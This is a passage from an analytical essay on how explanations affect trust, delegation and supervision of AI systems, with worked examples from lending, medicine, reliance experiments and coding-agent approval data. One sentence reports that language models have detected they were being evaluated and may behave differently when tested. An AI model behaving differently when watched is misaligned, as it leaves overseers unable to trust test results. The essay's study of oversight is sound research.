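Before delegating a task, a person has to decide which parts of it to hand over, if any. An officer might learn from an explanation of the credit model that it estimates income from monthly salary payments, which self-employed applicants don't have. She then gives the model the applications from salaried applicants and reviews the others herself. She reads the explanation once, and it informs her decision about thousands of applications she will never open. Such an explanation supports delegation even when it leads her to hand over less, because it gives her good reason not to check the applications she does hand over.

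While the model is working, the person who delegated to it has to decide whether to step in. A loan officer who reads the reasons for each score before she approves a loan is using the model as an adviser and deciding the application herself. Her decisions may be better as a result, but she is no longer delegating them. A system can also give explanations only in exceptional cases. For example, the model might return the files it can't assess, each with a note giving the reason, such as income from abroad. The officer then reads those notes and leaves the other files to the model. This is safe only if the model returns most of the files it can't assess.

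Afterwards, people have to decide whether to keep delegating and who should answer for any failure. Suppose several borrowers default in the same month. An explanation of their scores might show that the vendor had changed the model, that a clerk had entered the wrong incomes, or that an officer had ignored a warning. The bank has already paid out those loans, so reading the explanation doesn't count as supervising them, but it may lead the bank to supervise later loans more closely. The explanation also supports delegation, because a bank that can trace a failure to the vendor and claim compensation has less to lose by leaving the model unsupervised.

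### When checking pays

Whether it makes sense to check each output depends partly on how much effort the check takes. The earlier calculation about large and small loans assumed that reading a file would reveal any mistake. If some mistakes would escape the reader, she should check an output when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from an error > cost of checking

This rule is only an illustration and ignores the possibility that she will overrule a correct score. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, use more elaborate functions to relate levels of trust to the costs of monitoring.

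Suppose the model gets 2 per cent of applications wrong, the officer would catch 80 per cent of those errors by opening the file, and each error costs 100.

| Situation | Benefit of checking one application | Cost of checking | Should she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 | 2 | No |
| An explanation halves the cost | 1.6 | 1 | Yes |
| She also gets evidence that the error rate is 0.5 per cent | 0.005 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.4 | 1 | No |

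The explanation in the second row makes supervision worthwhile, so by the delegation criterion she trusts the model less. Her opinion of the model hasn't changed, and the bank gains 0.6 per application. A researcher who counted unsupervised approvals as trust would conclude that the explanation had damaged trust. The evidence in the third row has the opposite effect and could come from a test that involves no explanation.

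Supervision here can also mean either the number of files she checks or the effort she spends on them. If the loss from an error were 200, the benefit of checking would be 3.2, and she would open every file even without an explanation. An explanation that halved the effort of each check would then halve her total effort without changing the number of checks. Taddeo's equation depends on the share of resources spent on supervising, so by that equation her trust would rise, although she would still check every file.

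An explanation of where a model goes wrong can reduce supervision without changing the model's accuracy. Suppose a bank's model is wrong about 11 of 100 self-employed applicants and 9 of 900 others. Checking a file costs 1, and an uncaught error costs 80. An officer who knows only the overall error rate of 2 per cent should check all 1,000 files, because each check prevents an average loss of 1.6. If she also knows where the errors fall, she should check only the self-employed applicants, for whom a check prevents an average loss of 8.8, compared with 0.8 for the others. The bank then saves 900 on checks and loses 720 to errors she would have caught, so it is better off by 180.

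A misleading explanation does harm by lowering the chance that a check catches an error. If a plausible list of reasons reassures the officer so that she catches only 40 per cent of errors, a check is worth 0.8, less than its cost of 1. She will probably keep checking, because she cannot tell that she has become worse at it.

### Trusting a doctor who does not fully trust the system

Ferrario and Loi come closest to stating the supervision difficulty. In their account, an explanation fosters trust only if it contributes to their ideal, a justified belief in the system that leads the user to monitor it less. They describe four doctors to show how belief and monitoring can combine:

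- a trained doctor who has used the system many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed its workings with the engineers, and so hardly monitors it;
- a careful doctor who thinks the system is useful but monitors it closely for errors that a skilled doctor should recognise;
- an enthusiast who doesn't monitor it because colleagues praise it or its interface is pleasant;
- a newcomer who started a few days ago, has no opinion of it yet and checks everything.

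Only the trained doctor meets the ideal. So the question is whether explanations can turn the other doctors into the trained one.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can justify trust as delegation. In the clinic, a doctor uses an explanation to decide whether a suspicious output is an error, which they count as monitoring. The doctor also still needs other forms of monitoring, such as discussing the output with colleagues or looking for bias in the training data. Ferrario and Loi accept that some doctors may monitor less when a system provides explanations, but say that the resulting trust would be unjustified.

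Before the system reaches the clinic, explanations can help engineers find and repair faults. Ferrario and Loi consider this contribution indirect and inessential. They say the reliability of the repaired system justifies the doctor's trust, and engineers can establish that reliability with tests that involve no explanations. They add that nobody should prefer an explainable model tested on little data to an unexplained one that has succeeded in many more varied cases.

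That advice is sound where such tests exist, but no test on the pneumonia records could show how asthma patients would fare at home. In that situation, an explanation can help with repairs, but it is also direct evidence about whether the model is safe to use unsupervised. Ferrario and Loi's claim that reliability "can be finally assessed independently of explainability" is therefore too general.

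Ferrario and Loi's more original proposal is to change who trusts whom. A patient usually deals with a doctor who uses an AI system, and they call the doctor and the system together an AI-user dyad. The patient is the trustor, and the doctor is part of what she trusts. Their example is an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether an image shows skin cancer. He hesitates to overrule it because, on average, it is more accurate than doctors with his experience. He then sees from an explanation that the parts of the image that contributed most to the system's answer lie far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement.

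The dermatologist has monitored the system a good deal, so by the delegation criterion he doesn't trust it with this image. But his monitoring gives his patient better grounds for accepting the diagnosis without questioning it. Ferrario and Loi use this to resolve the apparent paradox that the public can trust AI only if it can trust some users not to trust the AI fully. The same reasoning resolves the supervision difficulty in a bank, where a manager can leave loan decisions to an officer and a model together because the officer reads the explanations.

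This works only if the doctor overrules the system in the right cases. Suppose he and the system disagree about 100 images and the system is right about 65 of them. If he always defers to the system, he makes 35 errors. If the marked regions lead him to overrule it on 40 images, and it was wrong about 30 of those, he makes only 15. But if the regions are uninformative and his 40 choices are no better than random, he can expect the system to have been wrong about only 14 of them, and to make 47 errors in total.

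Ferrario and Loi think that data on how well particular doctors work with a system is hard to produce and unlikely to reach patients, partly because a doctor with poor results would be stigmatised. They therefore suggest that patients treat the availability of explanations as a stand-in for the reliability of doctor and system together. They acknowledge that their argument is a priori and that researchers still have to test it. Until someone shows that explanations make such pairs more accurate, the availability of explanations gives patients little evidence of reliability.

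### When explaining takes too long

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) makes a different argument, that people need trust because explanation often fails. It treats explaining as a search for common ground, in which the explainer has to find something the listener already understands and build from there. In one example, an engineer has to explain to a doctor a diagnostic system that combines the answers of many decision trees. The doctor could grasp this quickly through a comparison with second opinions, but the engineer may start with the mathematics, and the consultation may end before he thinks of a better way.

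In their mathematical model, the explainer has *N* ideas, including the one to explain, and the listener shares *K* of the others. The explainer tries his ideas one at a time until he reaches a shared one. If he can get from any idea to any other, the average number of attempts is

*N* / (*K* + 1)

With 300 ideas, this is 100 attempts if they share two and 10 if they share 29.

Neither person knows *K*, and each failure makes a small *K* more likely. Suppose they start by considering every possible number of shared ideas equally likely. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 1/2 at first, 1/3 after one failure, and 1/10 after eight. If success is worth ten times the effort of an attempt, they should stop after eight failures, because the expected gain from another attempt would only equal the effort. If they actually share two ideas, they have only about a 5 per cent chance of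 finding one by then, so they will usually be right to give up even though an explanation exists.

People who are confident that they have a lot in common should persist longer, because a few failures hardly change their estimate of how much they share. An explainer who knows more may have less reason to begin, since the same number of shared ideas is harder to find among more ideas. Truong and colleagues stress that all this happens between honest, motivated people who communicate perfectly. The search would be harder still if some ideas led only to a few others, as in real bodies of knowledge.

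They conclude that users of an expert system must sometimes choose between rejecting a valuable output and accepting it on trust. They consider trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts a conclusion on trust can't adapt it to new circumstances or pass on the reasons for it. They also warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, and that people who find these satisfying may ask for fewer explanations in future. This would look like growing trust by the delegation criterion, but the trust would be unwarranted, because a worse model with equally fluent explanations would have produced it too.

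The model makes explaining look harder than it usually is. When an explanation fails, its explainer learns only that there is probably less common ground, but an engineer or a language model can ask the doctor what she knows. The model also requires the explanation to connect the new idea fully to what the listener understands. An officer who wants to know when to open a file needs much less, perhaps only to know that the AI does badly with foreign incomes.

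The failure of an explanation doesn't make trust inevitable either, since the officer can reject the output or test the system in another way. Truong and colleagues recommend that developers build up verifiable track records in particular fields, so that people can trust AI systems as they trust calculators. Such records help people decide whether to delegate even if they don't understand how the system works.

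### What organisations mean by delegation

The difficulty of supervision is more pressing for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps using tools such as email, a web browser or a company's database. A bank might tell an agent to process a loan application from start to finish. The agent requests missing payslips, compares them with the tax return, orders a valuation and drafts the contract. If it takes 50 steps and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Leaving the agent unsupervised is risky, but someone who has to understand and approve all 50 steps saves little work by delegating them.

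Recent writers on AI agents draw on theories of how organisations delegate. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), describes delegation as one party authorising another to act on its behalf, within limits and under continued supervision. The party who delegates, called the principal, gains from the agent's expertise but loses some control, partly because the agent knows things that she doesn't. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper to argue that delegation saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when the agent's aims differ from hers and its behaviour is hard to monitor. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), monitoring reduces the resulting loss without eliminating it, and for AI agents it takes the form of records, explanations and constraints.

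Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, take a similar view in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They say delegating a task includes transferring authority and responsibility for it and monitoring the work. They define trust separately, as the principal's degree of belief that the agent can carry out the task within its explicit constraints and according to her implicit intent, which is close to the confidence criterion. Higher trust lets her monitor the agent less, so reduced supervision is an effect of trust rather than part of its definition.

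This usage challenges Taddeo's view that delegation without supervision is the mark of trust. A board of directors that reads its chief executive's quarterly reports has still delegated the running of the company to her, and it would be strange to conclude that the board distrusts her because it reads them. If supervision is a normal part of delegation, it is weak evidence of whether there is trust.

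Taddeo could reply that the board does leave many things unsupervised. It doesn't watch the chief executive hire her staff or negotiate with suppliers, and these are the things it trusts her with. The delegation criterion still holds if we apply it to the decisions a trustee may make alone, not to the whole job. This version is also useful for AI agents, because a user has to specify which decisions the agent may make alone.

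### Limits, approvals and reports

One way to specify them is to restrict what the agent can do. The bank could let its agent order valuations costing up to $500 and read, but not change, customers' records. Tomašev and colleagues recommend standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For critical work, they recommend temporary permissions that cover a single task and sometimes require a person's approval first. An agent that passes part of its work to another agent should pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

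Limits support delegation because they reduce the possible loss. In the example, checking costs 1, an error costs 100, and a check is worth 1.6. If a limit keeps the loss to 40, a check is worth only 0.64, which is less than it costs, so the officer can stop checking even if her opinion of the agent hasn't improved. Before the work starts, she needs an explanation of what the agent can do and which actions she won't be able to reverse, so that she can set sensible limits.

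When the officer supervises the agent during the work by approving each step, explanations have an obvious purpose, because she has to know why it wants to email the applicant's employer before she can sensibly agree. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start to approve them without proper checks. If tiredness reduces the officer's chance of catching an error from 0.8 to 0.1, each approval is worth 0.2 and still takes her time. She has then effectively stopped supervising because she is tired, not because she is confident in the agent. If something goes wrong, she may also take the blame for an outcome she didn't really control.

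Tomašev and colleagues would therefore let agents proceed when a task is routine or its outcome fairly certain, and require a justification or a human decision when something unexpected happens. They also propose dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part. An officer can check the income in a draft contract against the tax return in a few seconds, without knowing how the agent arrived at the figure. Explanations of the agent's reasoning are more useful for parts that can't be checked this way, such as judging whether an applicant's business plan is realistic.

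Even careful approval may leave the agent with most of the influence. *Behavioural feasible set* applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. If the agent presents three possible loans and describes the advantages of each, the officer chooses among them but never sees the options it left out. An explanation of the three won't help her with this, because she would need to know what else the agent considered.

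Activity reports come after the work. Mateescu thinks users must be able to reconstruct what an agent did, under whose authority and for which goal, but needn't understand its internal workings. A log kept by the bank's own computers is good evidence of what the agent did. Research on the faithfulness of such reasoning suggests that the agent's written account of why it did so is weaker evidence. Because reports can't prevent an irreversible mistake, Mateescu also asks that users be able to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions.

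When one agent passes work to a second and the second to a third, the user can't be expected to inspect them all. In Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, each agent checks the one it gave work to and sends a signed report back up the chain. At certain points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for renewed authority. An agent can't lose money or reputation the way a person can, so its liability is meaningful only if a company or an insurer takes it on.

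Reports are also the natural basis for deciding whether to supervise less, but it matters which results they contain. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) includes a corrector in its definition of delegation, someone who reviews some of the agent's outputs and repairs them, and holds that the agent's authority should depend on its success rate before correction. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 contracts for a bank and gets 850 right, and a reviewer corrects 120 of the other 150. The bank then sends out contracts that are 97 per cent correct, but if it dismisses the reviewer because of that figure, the figure will fall to 85. Even the rate before correction may overstate the agent's reliability if the agent behaves differently when tested, and Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated.

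## How experiments measure trust, and what explanations do to it

Suppose a bank adds explanations to its credit model and wants to know how they affect its officers' trust. It could ask the officers to rate the model, count how often they follow its scores, let them choose which files to leave to it, or record how many files they still open. An explanation can raise one of these measures without changing another, so the result depends partly on which one the bank treats as trust.

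| What researchers record | Closest idea |
|---|---|
| Answers to a trust questionnaire | Confidence |
| How often people agree with the system's advice, or switch to it | Reliance |
| How often people leave a case to the system before seeing its answer | Delegation, if they don't check the answer afterwards |
| How often people check the system's work | Delegation, with less checking meaning more trust |

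### Ratings, agreement and handing over

*Trust and Reliance in XAI*, by Scharowski and colleagues, contrasts two experiments from 2019, one in which explanations raised trust and one in which they did not. The results could differ because the experiments measured trust differently. In the first, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction. In the second, Hao-Fei Cheng and coauthors showed people how an algorithm decides on university admissions, and measured trust with a survey scale.

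Both results could be true of the same people. They might follow a program's answer on 60 of 100 reviews without explanations and on 70 with them, because highlighted phrases help them decide ten reviews they had found hard. They might still rate the program 4.5 out of 7, as before, because those ten reviews did not change their opinion of it. Ratings can also differ when reliance does not. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and others in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

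Questionnaires come closest to the confidence criterion, but they rarely cover only what people expect a system to do. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) put together a questionnaire from older scales to ask participants whether the AI can provide reliable support and whether they trust it to keep their best interests in mind. Someone could be sure that a program recognises fake reviews and have no idea how to answer the second question. A bank that wanted to measure only confidence could ask an officer how many of the next 100 scores she expects to be right, and later compare her answer with the number that were right.

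Counts of agreement can also mislead because they go up when an officer and a model reach the same decision independently, even though the model had no influence on her. Many researchers therefore have people decide alone, then show them the advice and let them revise their decision. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance they reviewed. For numerical estimates, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. If a valuer first puts a house at $200,000, hears $240,000 from an AI system and settles on $230,000, she has moved $30,000 out of a possible $40,000, so the weight is 0.75.

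In every view of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis describe, the person makes the final decision and does not hand control to the AI. Most research on reliance therefore studies people supervising the AI, and can show little about trust if trust requires delegation.

To measure delegation, researchers have to let people hand a case over to the machine. In the "trust fall" experiment, published in 2016, participants first get to know a machine, then choose whether to rely on its answers or solve the problems themselves. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, call leaving a task to an AI system "reliance" and accepting an answer it has already given "compliance". They adapted the distinction from earlier reviews, including a 2021 survey by Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux of methods for studying trust in AI-assisted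 decisions. Philosophers would call both reliance, but someone who accepts an answer after seeing it may have checked it first.

### Following right advice and resisting wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues think that a good measure should separate people who can tell right advice from wrong from people who simply follow a lot of it. They propose two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right

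relative self-reliance = cases where the person held firm / cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong

Suppose an officer decides 100 applications, first alone and then with the model's advice. In 40 of them, she is wrong at first and the model is right. She switches to the model's answer in 28, so her relative AI reliance is 28/40 = 0.70. In another 10, she is right at first and the model is wrong. She keeps her answer in 4, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40. The ratios exclude the other 50, where she and the model agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether she was relying on the model or on herself.

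If 45 of those 50 shared decisions are right, she makes 28 + 4 + 45 = 77 right decisions, compared with 55 on her own and 85 for the model alone. She agrees with the model in 84 of 100 cases, which a study that counted agreement would report as high trust. But when they initially disagree, she switches to right advice 70 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 60 per cent of the time, so she can barely tell right advice from wrong.

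Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the AI-reliance ratio and 0 on the self-reliance ratio, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. An explanation that only makes people more compliant therefore raises AI reliance and lowers self-reliance. To show that an explanation helps people judge advice, researchers have to find that one ratio rises without a matching fall in the other.

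Scoring well on both ratios requires looking at each case. An officer who lets the model decide small loans unsupervised has a self-reliance of 0, even if opening those files would cost the bank more than it saved. Schemmer and colleagues say that which scores are good enough depends on the task. When the goal is performance, they call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. By this standard, the officer's 77 right decisions are not enough, and neither are the 85 she would get by handing over everything, since that only matches the model's accuracy. They do accept that people should always follow a more accurate AI if its errors have no detectable pattern.

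### An experiment with hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues also ran an experiment, with 200 people recruited online. Participants again had to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, with advice from a program that classified 86 per cent of reviews correctly. Half of them saw only the advice. The other half also saw words in the review highlighted by LIME according to how much each had influenced the program. Everyone judged 16 reviews, once before seeing the advice and once after, and earned 12 cents for each correct decision.

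| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Rated trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Right decisions before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Right decisions after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The questionnaire showed no increase in trust from the explanations, but participants who saw them switched to correct advice more often, a difference that just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). The disagreement between Lai and Tan's result and Cheng and coauthors' therefore appeared within a single experiment.

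Schemmer and colleagues are too confident in ruling out that people simply followed more advice. They argue that this would have significantly lowered people's self-reliance. Self-reliance did fall by 2.4 points, and with samples of this size the true effect could be anything from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about five. A ten-point fall would be as large as the gain in AI reliance.

The program's advice was also much less accurate than usual. To get enough cases of each kind, Schemmer and colleagues picked eight reviews that the program had judged correctly and eight it had misjudged, so anyone who always followed its advice would have been right half the time. Participants did not know how accurate the program was and, after two practice reviews, were never told whether their answers were right. The similar trust ratings may only show that neither group had much information for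 judging the program.

### When explanations make wrong advice more persuasive

The earlier results that Schemmer and colleagues collected were mixed. Highlighting the features behind a prediction improved reliance in experiments by Yang et al. (2020) and Wang and Yin (2021), but worsened it in experiments by Bansal et al. (2021) and Buçinca et al. (2021).

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that show the important features, explanations that show example cases, both together, and no explanation. Examples made people better at accepting right advice, with a relative AI reliance 0.3 to 32.9 per cent higher than with features alone (a 99 per cent confidence interval). But people who saw examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. Their relative self-reliance was 1.0 to 24.6 per cent lower (a 95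 per cent interval).

Both intervals come close to zero at one end, so the effects may be small, but we would expect this pattern if examples mainly made people more compliant. A loan officer who sees that a past borrower with similar debts defaulted may find the comparison hard to dismiss, whether or not the model is right about the current applicant. If the bank counted agreement as trust, it would consider these explanations a success.

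### Handing over images before seeing the answer

Maehigashi and colleagues analysed the behaviour of 209 people who each judged 50 images. Some judged whether a body shape was normal or obese, and others had the harder task of judging whether a face was awake or drowsy. One group decided, before seeing the AI's answer, whether to leave an image to the AI or judge it themselves. The other group saw the answer and accepted or rejected it. Some participants also saw heatmaps, either easy or hard to interpret, of the regions the AI had attended to. After every ten images, everyone rated how reliable and competent the AI was and how secure and comfortable it made them feel.

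When people accepted or rejected an AI's answers about drowsiness, merely showing them a heatmap lowered both kinds of trust, while heatmaps that were easier to interpret raised both. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that people look for a justification when a task is hard and trust the AI less when they can't understand the one they get.

Unexpectedly, people in the drowsiness task who rated the AI as more reliable and competent left fewer images to it and accepted fewer of its answers. Maehigashi and colleagues had told participants that the AI would learn from their answers, and they think that those who believed in the AI may have wanted to teach it. A simpler reason for not handing over images is that people in an earlier test had been more accurate than the AI at both tasks. A participant could think well of the AI and still correctly prefer her own judgement, like the radiologist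 who reads every scan herself.

The group that could leave images to the AI came closest to delegating without supervision, because they couldn't correct its answer once they had handed over an image. They saw a heatmap only for the images they handed over, and only afterwards. The heatmap therefore couldn't help them decide whether to hand over that image, though it could affect what they did with later ones. A bank that wanted explanations to guide delegation would have to give them to its officers before they decided whether to delegate.

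### Explanations in plain language

Newer systems can explain their advice in ordinary sentences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested such explanations with advice from a multi-modal AI system, which uses several kinds of input, such as text and images. Participants got either a single combined piece of advice or separate advice for each kind of input, in both cases with or without an explanation.

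Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and by 3.8 points with separate advice. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain therefore came from participants following right advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

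A gain of this kind depends on how often the AI is right in the experiment. Suppose explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow right advice and 2 percentage points less likely to override wrong advice. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, people make 4 more good decisions and 0.4 more bad ones, for a net gain of 3.6. If it is right in only 20, they make 1 more good decision and 1.6 more bad ones, for a net loss of 0.6. A researcher could therefore change the apparent value of the same explanations by choosing different cases.

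*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared what people said about relying on an AI system with what they did. Participants' scores on a scale of trust and intended reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the system's recommendations. This moderate correlation accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so. The scores correlated more weakly, at 0.26, with how often participants used the AI's explanations.

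Participants could also consult the evidence underlying the advice, and those who used it more gave lower scores. We would expect this under the delegation criterion, since consulting the evidence is a way of checking. But the correlation does not show which came first. People may have checked because they doubted the system, or come to doubt it because of what they found. Only in the second case would more evidence have changed anyone's confidence.

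Raees and Papangelis report that explanations based on features or examples had no effect on appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed. Asking for second opinions helped, and so did "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case before they accept advice. They also cite a finding that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth the effort, such as when a mistake could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email. People judging the mood of a tweet have less reason to be careful. So an explanation may fail to improve decisions in an experiment because the participants have little reason to read it.

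### A correlation across ninety studies

Atf and Lewis searched for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned explainability and trust, found 1,305, and combined the results of 90. The pooled correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it was 0.196, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this correlation moderate in some places and weak in others, but the scale they cite classes anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak.

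Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. If the correlation came from experiments in which half the participants got explanations, it would mean a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two halves. On the 7-point trust scale in the hotel-review experiment, that would be almost half a point, but the actual gap was 0.05 points in the opposite direction.

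The narrow interval describes only the average across studies. Atf and Lewis attribute about 78 per cent of the variation in the studies' results to real differences between them (heterogeneity) and the rest to chance. They give the variance of the true correlations as 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. A developer who adds an explanation to a product could therefore find almost no link with trust or a fairly substantial one.

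Some of this variation may come from what the studies measured. According to Atf and Lewis, 60 of them used questionnaires and 30 used qualitative methods, such as interviews and observation. They excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, so the 30 presumably reported some. But to get a correlation from an interview, researchers have to turn what people said into numbers, and two teams could do this very differently. As a hypothetical example, if the 60 questionnaire studies averaged a correlation of 0.10 and the other 30 averaged 0.39, the overall average would be 0.20, which matches neither group's average.

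It is also unclear what a designer can conclude from a correlation between explainability and trust. If people rate both how well they understand a system and how much they trust it, those who like its interface may rate both highly. In that case, better explanations might not raise trust. A positive correlation is also not always desirable. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, the explanations worked because they made students trust a bad classifier less, and a result like that would lower the pooled correlation.

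### What a rise in trust leaves unsaid

Miller similarly complains in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* that most studies ask people to fill in a trust scale and count an increase as a success, without knowing whether the participants ought to trust the model. If one explanation produces more trust than another, Miller considers the difference meaningless unless we know how trustworthy the model was.

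Researchers should therefore vary the model's quality, as the three-step test for warranted trust also requires. In a design that Miller takes from Huber and others, participants use an explanation method to get to know two agents, one better than the other. They then choose which agent should do each task, without seeing the agents' answers. If participants choose the better agent in 80 of 100 tasks with the new explanations and in 60 with the old ones, the new explanations have helped them delegate better, whether or not anyone's ratings rose. In a related design, each participant chooses between giving the task to a single agent and doing it herself.

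Miller also describes a formula by Schmidt and Biessmann, which avoids questionnaires altogether:

trust = information shared by the person's and the AI's answers / information shared by the person's answers and the truth

A result above 1 is supposed to mean too much trust, and one below 1 too little. Miller objects that the result measures agreement with the AI rather than a choice to rely on it. It also doesn't measure agreement reliably, because someone who always gave the opposite of the AI's answer would score as high as someone who always copied it. In both cases, the person's answer can be worked out from the AI's.

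Miller also requires that participants have something to lose, since without risk they don't need trust. Experimenters usually offer small payments for right answers, though points in a game can also work. After one of Miller's own experiments, people asked to take part again without pay so they could climb a leaderboard that participants had made. Miller warns against drawing conclusions about high-stakes decisions from such small risks.

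The warning matters more for trust as delegation than for trust as confidence. Stakes affect whether a model's work is worth checking, but not how often someone expects it to be right. Low stakes in the laboratory may therefore make people look far more willing to delegate than they would be at work, while leaving a measure of their confidence fairly accurate.

In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) doubt that trust scores mean much. They ask what a score of 5 out of 7 stands for, and whether the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. They also point out that two people might give self-driving cars the same score even though a failure would delay one of them and kill the other. The matching scores are reasonable if they measure confidence, since both people can expect the same performance. But a designer would be making a serious mistake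 by using them to decide how closely each passenger should watch the road.

Benk and colleagues also criticise the usual set-up, in which crowd workers or machine-learning experts check a series of outputs in a single session. In an orthopaedic clinic, surgeons, patients and engineers deal with the same fracture-detection system in different ways over months. Researchers could measure trust in each of these relationships and combine the results. Or they could study something other than trust, such as whether the explanations are useful. The second suggestion is easier to carry out, and a hospital would not have to decide how much weight to give a surgeon's trust rating relative to a patient's.

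Some mathematical models relate trust to how much a person plans to monitor and what she stands to lose. As of 2022, Benk and colleagues knew of no experiment on people and AI that had used one. But software often records what its users check, so some of the data required to apply these models already exists outside the laboratory.

### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, let users choose how closely to supervise them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code can read files freely but by default needs the user's approval for actions such as changing a file or running a command. Users can also switch to a mode that approves these actions automatically.

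Anthropic published a study in 2026 of how people use these settings. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to the technology site The Decoder. Blockchain News reports that the share is over 40 per cent among people who have used the agent for 750 sessions, and that new users interrupt it in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent.

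Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, and they also interrupt more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* suggests that they stop reviewing each action and step in only when they need to. This interpretation is better than treating automatic approval as a sign of trust and interruption as a sign of distrust, since experienced users would then seem to have more of both. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse to approve it, but once she has turned off the approval requests, she has to interrupt. Experienced users have changed how they supervise, and some of them may supervise as much as they ever did.

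Neither figure measures how often people check. A user who watches for an hour and sees nothing wrong never interrupts, so in the data she looks the same as someone who walked away. Approvals don't prove that anyone looked either, since the log records an approval whether or not the user examined the step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges the problem Tomašev and colleagues warn about, that people who have to approve many actions eventually stop paying close attention.

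Users also do much of their checking after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns but objected to the agent's response after about 46 per cent of their prompts. They objected at a similar rate even in sessions where they left all the coding to the agent, so they were still judging the work they had delegated. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, so relying on it to raise every doubtful point would be risky.

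The data can show even less about confidence. The rise from 20 to 40 per cent might mean that people expect better work from the agent as they get to know it. But the rise could also happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always approve automatically and 800 never do. If 100 of the first group and 150 of the second are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the share of automatic approval will have risen from 20 to 40 per cent because a larger share of the cautious users stopped using the agent.

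People who change their settings may have reasons other than confidence. They may be tired of clicking, or they may have restricted the agent to a part of the computer where it can do little harm. Anthropic notes, in a text The Greek Courier reprinted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval is the default, so some of the rise may come from people who always wanted the agent to have more independence and have now found the setting.

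A researcher could separate these possibilities by asking users before a session how many of the agent's changes they expect to be right, then recording which changes they open. Someone who expects 95 of 100 to be right and opens all of them is confident but still supervising. If a user expects only 60 to be right and opens none, they have delegated without much confidence, perhaps because the program is a toy and it doesn't matter if it breaks.
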